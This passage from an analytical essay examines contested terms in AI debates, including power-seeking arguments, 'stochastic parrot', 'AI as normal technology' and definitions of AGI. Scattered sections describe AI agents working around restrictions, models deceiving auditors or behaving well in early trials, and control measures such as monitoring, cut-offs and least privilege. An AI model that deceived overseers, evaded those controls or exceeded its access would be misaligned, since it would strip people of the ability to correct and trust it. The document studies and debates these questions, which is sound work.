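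This evidence adds little to the case for Goal Realization, since nobody seriously doubts that access and resources are useful, and it doesn't directly support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An agent that works around a restriction to finish a programming task hasn't shown that it would disempower humanity. But it would be unreasonable to demand direct evidence of the catastrophic claim before taking it seriously, since nobody could collect that evidence safely. Anyone predicting what much more capable systems will do has to argue from smaller failures and explain why those failures would or wouldn't grow.

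### Applying the tests

Neither complaint proves a motte-and-bailey move. Bostrom explained intelligence in two ways, but Müller and Cannon don't show him retreating from one meaning to the other when challenged and later returning to the first. They accuse him and others of plain equivocation, which a defender can fix by using one sense throughout.

Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting" because they prove something about avoiding shutdown, while the case for catastrophe needs a claim about disempowering humanity. This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the theorem as proof that AI will try to take over, and who thereby treats arguments for a motte as support for a bailey. But Turner and colleagues labelled their stronger claim a conjecture, and Turner's later warnings weakened the claims. Thorstad doesn't cite a case where they dropped the conjecture when challenged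 and took it up again afterwards.

The sixth test, on persuasive definitions, is harder to decide. "Power" is an alarming word, and Turner and colleagues gave it a technical sense that covers a robot avoiding breaking a vase. They defined the word openly and gave their reasons, so the charge fails against the paper, though it would hold against anyone who repeated the title to the public without the definition.

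Critics of those worried about AI risk can overreach in the same way. Müller and Cannon examined one argument with two premises, yet in the heading of their conclusion they claim that there is, as yet, no sound argument for existential risk from AI. Carlsmith had published his six-premise argument three months before their paper came out, but they don't discuss it. They end by admitting that there may be a sound argument they haven't considered, which is a much more modest claim than the one in the heading.

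## What critics mean by "stochastic parrot"

Opponents also accuse AI sceptics of shifting their ground, most often over the phrase "stochastic parrot". The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper about language models, which are systems that learn to predict text. "Stochastic" means involving chance. People now often use the phrase to dismiss AI, and some opponents complain that nobody can refute it because it has no settled meaning.

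### Form without meaning

In their 2021 paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues define the term while explaining why readers mistake a model's output for meaningful text. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms tend to combine, "but without any reference to meaning". Much of the paper concerns other problems, such as the energy that large models use and the prejudices they pick up from the internet.

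The argument behind this comes from *Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller:

1. A language pairs forms, such as sounds or written words, with meanings.
2. A language model learns only from forms.
3. So it has no access to the meanings.

Bender and Koller illustrated this with an octopus. Two people live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through a cable on the seabed. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, though it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place. Its small talk is convincing. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

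If this is right, we need another explanation for why a model's text seems to mean something. Bender, Gebru and colleagues answer that readers supply the meaning. A person reading a letter builds up a picture of the writer, including what she believes and what she assumes the reader already knows. People do this so readily that they do it even with text nobody meant. If a leak left a stain on your ceiling that looked like the words "go home", you would read the words at once, though nobody had written them. In a footnote, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" suggests judging whether a system has anything to communicate by asking whether it, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces.

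On this account, a fluent model can still be a stochastic parrot. The danger comes from its fluency, because people will trust convincing text as though someone meant what it says.

The 2021 paper also cites evidence from tests of understanding. Language models had scored well on these tests, but researchers found that the models were relying on accidental clues in the questions, and showed this by removing the clues. If a better model passed the corrected tests, as one might, this evidence would no longer count against it. The argument from form would be unaffected, because it concerns what a model learns from, not its scores.

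### Seven versions of the claim

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that people use "stochastic parrot" for at least seven different claims. Critics who are refuted on one claim can switch to another without admitting it, though the post adds that they may not intend to.

| Version | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | A model picks each word from statistics about which words followed which in its training data | Internal states that track something besides word sequences and affect the output |
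| Unreasoning | Even a model's correct answers come from the wrong kind of inner process | Finding the right process inside a model, once critics have said what it is |
| Optimisation artefact | A model's competence is shallow and will collapse on unfamiliar problems | Reliable success on problems unlike those in training |
| Frozen | A model can't revise its beliefs, because its parameters stay fixed after training | A system that takes in new evidence and changes its answers accordingly |
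| Teleological | A model has no goals of its own | Persistent pursuit of goals that nobody gave it |
| Social normative | A model can't answer for what it asserts, so it doesn't take part in reasoning | No performance, only an argument that reasoning doesn't require accountability, or a society that held models accountable |
| Spiritual | A model lacks consciousness, a soul or something else that computation can't provide | Nothing a machine could do |

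The Markovian and unreasoning versions are about how a model produces its text. The optimisation-artefact, frozen and teleological versions are mainly about what a model can do. The social normative version is about how people ought to treat the systems. The author says that serious critics don't hold the spiritual version, even when they sound as if they do.

One commenter noticed that the list leaves out the connection between words and things in the world, which philosophers call grounding. This is a serious omission, because Bender and Koller's argument centred on a claim about meaning, and the author mentions that argument only in a footnote.

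The same commenter disputed the post author's view that the 2021 definition describes a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the present state. Bender, Gebru and colleagues explicitly contrast newer models with older ones that looked at about five words at a time. The label also proves little by itself, because any model that reads a limited stretch of text and picks the next word by chance is technically a Markov chain if you count the whole stretch as its present state. It doesn't settle the more interesting question of whether the model does more than consult statistics about words.

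In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro describes how Li and colleagues trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using lists of moves and never showing it a board. When they examined its internal states, they found an accurate representation of the board, which it had worked out from the lists. Gilestro also points out that one well-known model with 70 billion parameters takes up 30 to 100 times less space than its training text, so it can't have stored all of it. But a stochastic parrot might need only a good summary of the text. The Othello result is stronger evidence against the label because it shows that what a model learns from its training data can include a representation of the board behind the moves.

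### "Three plus five equals"

Bender and Koller also made a claim about what language models could do, which now looks wrong. In an appendix to the 2020 paper, they prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with the words "Three plus five equals" and looked at five of its completions. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and argued that it was beyond "any pure LM", because a sum refers to something outside language, the world of arithmetic. A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* calls this a favourite example of a sceptic's failed prediction.

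The word "pure" restricts the claim to models that learn only by predicting text. Developers also train today's chatbots on human ratings of their answers, and often connect them to calculators and other tools. A chatbot that can add therefore does not clearly refute the claim.

Bender and Koller were wrong about what a system can learn to do from form alone. The original GPT-3, which OpenAI trained only to predict text, could already add two-digit numbers in 2020. Gilestro cites work by Nanda and colleagues on small models that learned modular arithmetic, which works as on a clock, where three hours after eleven is two. They found that the models had learned a general procedure that also worked on sums they hadn't seen.

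Evidence from mathematics also counts against the optimisation-artefact version. Gilestro describes a 2026 project in which Feng and colleagues ran an AI research agent on 700 open conjectures from a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent produced apparently new solutions to five of them. Mathematicians confirmed that all five were correct, and one has also been formalised in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The researchers warned of "subconscious plagiarism", meaning that the agent might have absorbed a solution indirectly from its training text, and they scanned its recorded reasoning to check that it hadn't simply retrieved the answers. That check can't rule out indirect borrowing, but a system whose skill collapsed on unfamiliar problems would be unlikely to solve five that were listed as open.

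### Why a proof doesn't settle the question of meaning

A proof checker compares the form of each line with the permitted rules, without using the meaning of the symbols. A correct proof therefore doesn't show that whatever produced it understood the meaning. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and a model's ability to do it is strong evidence that something inside the model tracks mathematical structure. But Bender can call that structure a pattern in form, and patterns in form are enough to do more in mathematics than in any other subject.

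She would find it harder to say this about the octopus. Bender and Koller's story depends on the octopus failing to help with the bear, but current models, trained on a great deal of text about bears, can give sensible advice about them, so the thought experiment failed as a prediction. The remaining claim is that nobody meant the advice, and that its words refer to bears only because people use them that way.

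The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) defends something like this in a line-by-line reading of the 2021 definition. He says a model that can look up whether a train has left the station is more useful than one without the timetable, but it still receives the state of the train as text and responds with more text. Bender, Gebru and colleagues also write that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Salvaggio admits that this invites an easy rebuttal, since much of the internet consists of people doing that. He replies that the data preserve what those people wrote but not their reasons for writing it.

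He has more trouble with the claim that a model's text isn't grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind. Companies use human ratings to fit their models' answers to an imagined reader, so the company's picture of the reader does shape the text. This also casts doubt on the second premise of the argument from form. A model trained on photographs, people's reactions or a robot's movements no longer learns from text alone. Defenders of the argument have to either explain why the extra training is just more form, as Salvaggio does with the timetable, or admit that the argument covers fewer systems than it did in 2021.

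The phrase "without any reference to meaning" can therefore mean either that a model doesn't intend to communicate anything, which is a modest claim, or that it can't do what people do by understanding things, which is a bold one. The solutions to Erdős's problems are evidence against the bold claim but have almost no bearing on the modest one.

### Bender's replies in 2026

Bender answered what she regards as misconceptions about the phrase in a 2026 post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*. She had restated the underlying argument that February in a lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*. She still holds that language pairs form with meaning, that the models receive only form as input, and that the octopus in the thought experiment learns only patterns in form. She also stresses that children learn to speak by interacting with other people, so she considers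 comparing a child to a language model misleading.

She made the same claim in 2020 and 2021, so she hasn't retreated to a safer one. But her slides summarise the 2020 paper without the sum that GPT-2 got wrong, and it would be better to withdraw that example openly than to omit it without comment.

Bender hasn't limited herself to the modest claim either. WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* reports her view that the systems "don't reason or create" and only put information together based on probability. When Salvaggio wrote in 2026 that AI was advancing, she asked how he was measuring that, given the state of evaluations, and what he thought the systems could do that she and her co-authors had said they couldn't. "Don't reason" could mean only that a model has no thoughts behind its words, but most people would expect a system that can't reason to fail at hard mathematics. Bender should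 say which sense she intends.

Bender's advice on how to treat the systems depends less on these disputes. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend describing a system by what people built it to do, and crediting or blaming the people who use it. Someone could follow this advice while believing that the systems are extremely capable. For example, a hospital can hold its managers responsible for a diagnostic program's mistakes however good the program is.

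By contrast, her co-author Margaret Mitchell argued in a 2026 post that the phrase applies to language models and not to the larger AI systems built around them, according to the LessWrong post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*. Mitchell also wrote that the phrase was meant to expose the mistake of inferring intelligence from fluent language. The LessWrong post questions whether this was the original purpose. Mitchell has the better case, because the 2021 definition appears in a discussion of why people mistake a model's output for meaningful text. Limiting the phrase to language models isn't a new retreat either, since the definition begins with "an LM".

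### The mimicry trap

Gilestro thinks that many people who call AI a parrot have made their view immune to evidence. In what he calls a mimicry trap, people start out convinced that a creature or machine can't be intelligent. When it does something they would count as a sign of intelligence in anyone else, they keep their conviction by reclassifying what it did as imitation.

Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who published a book of poems in 1773. Eighteen prominent citizens had to sign a statement that she had written them. Thomas Jefferson later called the poems published under her name "below the dignity of criticism". Gilestro says that the moral situations are not comparable and that he is comparing only the reasoning.

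Gilestro finds the same reasoning in the study of animals. In one experiment, bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. When their turn came, they rolled the nearest ball, even though they had seen the other bee move one further away, so they weren't simply copying. Gilestro says people still insisted that insects have only reflexes. With machines, he says, people praised chess as a peak of human intelligence until a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and then called it mere calculation. They stopped treating Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, as decisive once language models began to pass it.

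Gilestro's history doesn't show any one person narrowing "intelligence" after each success so that machines are never called intelligent, which would be a persuasive definition in reverse. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, whom he discusses, published their objections to Turing's test around 1980, decades before any machine passed it. Calling a machine's performance "mere mimicry" is closer to a persuasive quasi-definition, since it makes the performance sound worse without describing it differently.

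Gilestro proposes asking critics to say now what a system would have to do before they would concede that it was no longer mimicking. Their answer must describe a test that somebody could run and that they would also accept for people and animals, and they must not change it when the results arrive. By this measure, anyone who insists on "genuine" intelligence but can't answer is in the trap.

Bender can give a partial answer. She set her criterion in 2020, when she and Koller argued that a system could not learn meaning from text alone, and children meet it because they learn language in the company of other people. Gilestro would object that nothing a system does could satisfy this criterion. His list of warning signs includes any argument that bases its conclusion on what a thing is, regardless of what it does.

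But some facts about a thing do depend on where it came from. A forged banknote that no bank can detect is still a forgery because of who printed it. Whether somebody meant a sentence may be the same kind of fact. This is the best reply to Gilestro, but it limits what critics can infer. A shop may still accept a forged note, and a model's proof may still be correct, or its plan may still work, even if the model meant nothing by it.

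Gilestro accepts that a critic may reasonably grant that a system is intelligent while denying that its words are grounded in the world. He also says that very few of his claims apply to a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The 2021 paper was about that kind of model.

### A change of mind in public

Salvaggio had extended the parrot metaphor to agentic systems, in which several copies of a model use tools and direct one another's work. He called them "stochastic flocks". In *On Flocks*, written earlier in 2026, he explains why he is stepping back from the image when discussing these systems. He had found that many people stop listening as soon as they hear "stochastic parrot". Mitchell's post also made him unsure that his extension of the metaphor was right.

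He says exactly what he is giving up and what he is keeping. He still believes that the systems don't think, and that people who read intentions into their output will be misled. His one quibble with the 2021 definition is with the phrase "without any reference to meaning", because a model's text does have meaning under some definitions used in his own field, media studies. Readers can check his later writing against what he said he would stop doing, so nobody could fairly accuse him of quietly returning to the old image.

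Bender was unimpressed. She thought misogyny had something to do with the hostility to the phrase, which Salvaggio accepted, and she asked him to consider the privilege that let him abandon it. It is reasonable to point out that some people face more hostility than others for defending an idea, but that is irrelevant to whether the image suits agentic systems.

Salvaggio is less convincing when he argues that the case against AI never rested on what the systems could do, so better systems leave it intact. That is true of many complaints, including those about energy use and hidden labour, but not of Bender and Koller's claim about addition, or of the failed tests that Bender, Gebru and colleagues cited as evidence that the models didn't understand language.

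### Who has shifted ground

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* accuses critics in general, so it fails the first test for a motte-and-bailey accusation, which requires one speaker or a doctrine that several speakers have declared. The post's footnotes show that the critics hold different views. Bender regards words such as "understanding" as fundamentally confused when applied to these models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the models lack the explicit symbols that reasoning needs, and he presents this as a claim that evidence could refute. If Marcus is wrong and Bender keeps her view, she hasn't changed her position.

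The 2021 paper is a joint statement, so its authors can fairly be asked to answer for it. It contains both an argument about meaning and evidence about ability, but the LessWrong author doesn't cite a case of any of them giving up a claim about ability when challenged and later returning to it. Bender comes closest to failing the sixth test, because "reason" and "understand" are words of praise and she uses them in a demanding sense that a radio audience may not recognise. But she has explained that sense at length elsewhere and argued for it.

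The phrase does most harm to the debate about risk when people use it to reassure. Suppose a columnist writes that nobody need fear an AI cyberattack, because chatbots are only parrots. A reader sends him examples of AI agents breaking into computer systems. He replies that he only meant the agents don't understand what they are doing, but the following week he again tells his readers that parrots are harmless. This is a motte-and-bailey move, because an agent can find a flaw in a bank's software without meaning anything by its words. Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, never took the phrase to be reassuring in this way. In 2025 she and other colleagues advised against developing autonomous agents, on safety grounds.

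## What is claimed by calling AI a "normal technology"

A columnist who wanted to calm readers about AI could call it a "normal technology". The phrase comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University. In their second sentence they count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so they don't use the word to mean that AI is unimportant. They chose it to oppose a picture of AI as something like a separate species, which they find in both the most hopeful and the most fearful predictions.

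"AI as Normal Technology" uses the phrase as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. The description is easy to accept if "normal" includes even the technologies that changed the world most. The prediction is much bolder, because it includes the claim that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Readers might accept the prediction only because they have already accepted the description and find the word "normal" soothing.

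### From a new method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor think people overestimate the speed of AI's effects because they treat several stages as one. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which more people and firms adopt it, often by changing how they work. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives an example from software. The language model is the method, an AI code editor is the product, and the early adopters are people who make simple apps with it.

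Each stage has its own speed limit. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits of electric dynamos still didn't show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners had electrified their plants but gained little until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

Where mistakes can do serious harm, the need for safety further slows the development and use of AI. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tests had partly given it the answer. Developers of self-driving cars have needed more than two decades of cautious trials, whereas the program AlphaZero learned to play superhuman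 chess in hours by playing against itself. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons for this: developers have to wait for real failures to learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects.

Many people can also use a technology without using it much. *AI as Normal Technology* cites a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The survey's economists estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which amounts to assuming that people got 25 per cent more done in the hours when they used AI (0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and 0.25 × 3.5 = 0.875). Even a gain that large adds little across the whole economy when people use AI for so few hours.

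### Why they expect people to stay in control

These claims concern how long change takes, and a slow change can still end badly, so Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about control. Many people who worry about AI risk doubt that anyone could stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they put their hopes in alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect alignment to remain a weak defence and think that people can limit how much power a system gets.

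"AI as Normal Technology" uses the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether a marketer or a thief will send it, so training the model to refuse won't do much good. Email filters and browser warnings work better, and they work whoever wrote the email. For AI that acts on its own, the essay recommends audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", which means a program can access only what its task requires.

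Narayanan and Kapoor also think firms would catch a dangerous machine early. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible, and it steals them. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it make important decisions. A cleverer machine might deliberately behave well in early trials, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. But they call such deception "a mere engineering problem", because developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to help detect it.

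Finally, they deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. The 2026 essay *AI is not normal technology* replies that this is true by construction, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. After losing to a chess computer in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted contests between teams that each paired a human with a computer, and argued for years that such teams beat the best machines. By about 2013, according to the essay, the human partner had become useless. A grandmaster who approves every move the computer suggests is still part of a team that plays as well as the computer, but he isn't deciding anything. So comparing AI with people who use AI can't show that people will stay in charge.

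Narayanan and Kapoor agree that in chess a human can hardly do better than defer to the AI. But they think that chess is unusual because it rewards speed, and that few important tasks resemble it. The critic cites protein structure prediction and theorem proving, where AI has gone well beyond what people had managed and speed was not the obstacle. These are good counterexamples to the claim about human ability, though neither involves a machine escaping human control.

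### Complaints about the word and about the forecast

*Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. The post argues that a machine able to run Apple for Tim Cook would think much as people do and might even be conscious. The phrase "normal technology", by contrast, makes people think of smartphones and autocorrect. One commenter replied that Cook might use many narrow tools, none of them remotely like a person. The author also worried about having misunderstood the view, which is some evidence that the name misleads careful readers.

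*AI is not normal technology* makes the sharper complaint that Narayanan and Kapoor slide from "impacts arrive gradually" to "this is continuous with past technologies" and then to "therefore AI is normal". Cooper found the same kind of slide in talk of the orthogonality thesis. A change can be gradual and still be unlike any before it, and slow adoption of AI is evidence about the institutions adopting it rather than about the technology.

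The objection is right about what AI is, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that their subject is the relationship between technology and society, and how fast institutions adopt a technology is part of that relationship. The objection is stronger against their prediction about control, because an AI system might take thirty years to reach most hospitals and still be dangerous in the first place anyone runs it.

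Scott Alexander and his colleagues develop that point in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They forecast that AI will start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years. They think Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, but that the boldest will set the pace. For example, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions once it was back online. The users who matter most to their forecast are AI companies, governments and armed forces. No regulator stops an AI company from using its newest model for research the day it is ready, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

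They also doubt that the defences against phishing would hold against a superintelligence. Good passwords keep out an ordinary thief, but a spy agency also has to worry that its own staff work for the enemy, and no email filter can help with that. Control, in their view, is useful for gaining time while AI is roughly as capable as people. They dispute the prediction itself, which is a better use of time than arguing about the word "normal", and they regard Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies".

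### "A very weak claim"

Narayanan and Kapoor answered their critics in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They say they never meant "mundane" or "predictable" by "normal", and weren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They write that they would ideally have called the essay "AI as Technology". They kept "normal" because the plainer title would not have made clear that they opposed the view of AI as an exception.

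Narayanan and Kapoor restate their core thesis that a long chain of causes runs from better AI to effects on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They conclude that people have many chances to shape what happens. They have found that many readers already think this way, which makes the thesis "almost tautological in many readers' minds", and they call it "a very weak claim".

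Narayanan and Kapoor mean that their thesis seems obvious to anyone who already shares their picture of how technology works, not that it is a tautology, which would be true whatever happens. They add that two contradictory worldviews can each seem obvious to the people who hold them. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) says something similar about jobs, arguing that obviously none will be left if AI does everything better than people can, and obviously some will if it doesn't. So theahura thinks the whole dispute is about how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, because they think that laws, habits and the slowness of experiments will limit AI however capable it is. That is a substantial claim, and many well-informed people reject it.

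Even the core thesis, that risks arise at deployment, is less modest than it looks, because "deploy" has two readings. If an AI company deploys a model whenever its own researchers start using it, hardly anyone would deny the thesis. But that reading includes the case that alarms the AI Futures Project, in which slow adoption by hospitals and factories offers no protection. If "deploy" means releasing a product to the public, deployment does give people time to react, but the worried camp rejects the claim that no serious risk arises before release. The ambiguity resembles what Shackel calls a Troll's Truism, although nothing suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor are exploiting it.

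Narayanan and Kapoor also write that anyone who shares their causal picture subscribes to the normal technology thesis. Elsewhere in the guide, they say that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A factory manager who agrees that new software takes years to pay off might not expect the thesis to include these claims. Narayanan and Kapoor enlist people with a mild claim and hold a strong one under the same name, which is the best evidence for the accusation against them.

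"AI as Normal Technology" also contains the best evidence against the charge of motte-and-bailey. It states that its arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one set and reject the other. Someone who wanted agreement about the economy to count in favour of the claim about control would have had no reason to write that.

### Evidence against the description

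Calling AI a "normal technology" would be wrong if people were already handing important decisions to it faster and more completely than they took up earlier technologies. The two sides disagree about whether this is happening. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The first figure could include a doctor who looked something up only once, and the second leaves out doctors who use AI only to plan treatment. Neither measures how often doctors change their minds because of what a chatbot tells them.

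In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) reported in May that American growth was average and unemployment was under 5 per cent. Jobs and pay were still rising for radiologists, whom many people had expected AI to replace. Yet according to *AI is not normal technology*, Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, had already written about 90 per cent of its own code. The diffusion argument predicts high AI output in some places alongside ordinary figures for the whole economy, because code doesn't add much to growth until somebody turns it into a product and other people change how they work. In June 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay arguing that AI hadn't replaced software engineers and wouldn't, which *At a glance*, their list of their own work, describes as an application of the framework.

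These figures don't support their view over the AI Futures Project's, though. Alexander and his colleagues wrote in 2025 that rapid self-improvement was two to ten years away, so they had no reason to expect unusual growth by May 2026 either.

Another difficulty is that "normal" covers so much. Thompson, who admires the essay, lists things that are normal for a new technology, including bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, a dangerous early period and arms races. If all of these are normal, both a boom and a crash in AI shares fit the description. Steady growth then can't strongly support it, because almost any other result would have fitted too.

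### Evidence against the prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor do make some definite predictions. They say AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

*AI is not normal technology* argues that events are already refuting both predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that language models forecast better than the median member of the public and were about 20 per cent behind the best human forecasters. It expected the models to match those forecasters by mid-2027. But Narayanan and Kapoor could accept a tie. They think the best human forecasters are already close to the limit that chance puts on accuracy, and if so, the models should catch up and then stop improving. Their prediction about forecasting fails only if the models go on to do much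 better than the best human teams.

On persuasion, the author cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, usually out-argued people in debates. People lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the study doesn't test the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made that objection to earlier studies, including one that measured whether a model could get people to give a £20 bonus to charity. The author also mentions suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. Those deaths are much closer to what the prediction covers, but they don't show how a chatbot compares with a trained human manipulator.

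Even if both forecasts came true, they would not settle whether people will keep control. The AI Futures Project points out that machines no smarter than the smartest people would still run many times faster, and that companies could copy them at will. More direct evidence against the prediction that people will keep control would be a system that passed its audits by deceiving the auditors and then did serious harm, or one that got past the limits on its access in ordinary use.

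According to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said in an interview that he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The early date is admirable, but the two sides would still have to agree on how reliable such an assistant must be to count as working.

Mixing a prediction with advice also makes it harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool that people "can and should" control. The guide adds that human choices could still bring about very different futures, including *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapidly self-improving machines. If that scenario happened, they could say that people had made the wrong choices. That would be a fair defense of the "should", but they would still need to reconsider whether people can control AI.

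### Evidence against the prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, which means preparing to absorb shocks and limit the damage. They oppose nonproliferation, which means trying to restrict who can obtain powerful AI, partly because they think it is unenforceable and partly because it would concentrate power in a few companies. Facts alone can't refute this advice, but they would weaken the case for it if attackers turned out to gain more than defenders from widely available models, or if governments managed to enforce the restrictions cheaply.

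*AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges which parts of its advice depend on AI being a normal technology. Whistleblower protections and incident reports would help whatever AI turns out to be, whereas releasing powerful models openly could make a superintelligence harder to control. People can also accept much of the advice without calling AI normal. *AI is not normal technology* argues that the recommended policies may be correct because AI isn't normal.

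### An announced meaning and a persuasive title

Narayanan and Kapoor told readers at once what they meant by "normal" and gave their reasons, so they meet Aberdein's rule for a legitimate redefinition. Their sense of the word may not even be new. A midwife who calls a birth normal means that it resembles other births closely enough for her to know what to do, not that the parents' lives will go on as before. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) introduces Narayanan's view similarly, as the claim that AI is close enough to past revolutionary technologies to come with a road map.

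Narayanan and Kapoor also chose the word "normal" for its effect and weren't willing to replace it with a plainer one. By Stevenson's standard, that makes theirs a persuasive definition, though an honest one. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, praised the phrase as a catchphrase fit for a bumper sticker and expected it to lead to "constructive misinterpretation". People who see only the catchphrase won't see the definition. Narayanan and Kapoor have since given the same name to their newsletter, formerly *AI Snake Oil*, and some critics of the industry dislike the change of tone. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), a talk in a series on AI in education, treats calling AI "normal" as a rhetorical act in itself. A teacher who wants chatbots out of her classroom may well hear the word as advice to get used to them.

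The charge of a motte-and-bailey move fails, mainly because Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately for their prediction that people will keep control of AI. They base it on audits, limits on access and the way firms test new machines, not on AI's resemblance to electricity. Those reasons may not be good enough, but critics can examine them, as the AI Futures Project has done.

Narayanan has changed his position on one point, what would happen if AI began to improve itself. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor said that their thesis held even then, though they admitted in a footnote that it was more likely to be wrong in that case. In July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, he called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory breakthrough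 would suddenly put everyone out of work. The following month, he and Kapoor reported from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. But Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of self-improvement by 2028 at 60 per cent, and if Clark is right, the exception may soon matter more than the general claim. Narayanan narrowed his claim in public, as a careful person should when the evidence is uncertain. He would be making a motte-and-bailey move if he used the exception to answer critics and then advised governments to plan as though it didn't exist.

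## Definitions of AGI, superintelligence and scheming

Narayanan and Kapoor explain what "normal technology" means in their essay, but nobody has similar authority to define "AGI", "superintelligence" or "scheming". Companies, critics and safety researchers define these words for their own purposes, and their choice of definition can make one side look right before anyone has examined an AI system.

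### Paid work, test scores and ordinary people

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a natural choice for a company that hopes to sell such work, but it leaves open whether work is measured by pay or by hours. Suppose desk jobs account for 60 per cent of a country's pay but only 40 per cent of its working hours, and a highly autonomous AI outperforms people at 90 per cent of desk work and at nothing else. The AI would count as AGI if work is measured by pay, because it outperforms people at 54 per cent of the total, but not if work is measured by hours, because the figure is then only 36 per cent.

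What counts as economically valuable work can also change as AI improves. If AI translates documents for almost nothing, people will soon spend very little on translation, and it will hardly count as economically valuable. The work that stays valuable will mostly be work that machines can't do, so AI could take over one occupation after another and still not meet the definition.

OpenAI has also used a looser definition. *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines the term as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". A system might seem smarter than nearly everyone who talks to it and still be unable to keep a shop's accounts for a month without help.

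*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) aims for a measurable definition. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult", and tests for it with tasks adapted from those psychologists give to people. Following a leading theory of human intelligence, it divides these abilities into ten areas: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to be AGI.

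GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it couldn't keep learning from experience as people do. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total depends partly on the weights. If knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing were worth 20 points each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40 equally, GPT-5 would score 74. The researchers recommend publishing all ten scores, since a system with a total of 90 could still be severely limited by an inability to store long-term memories.

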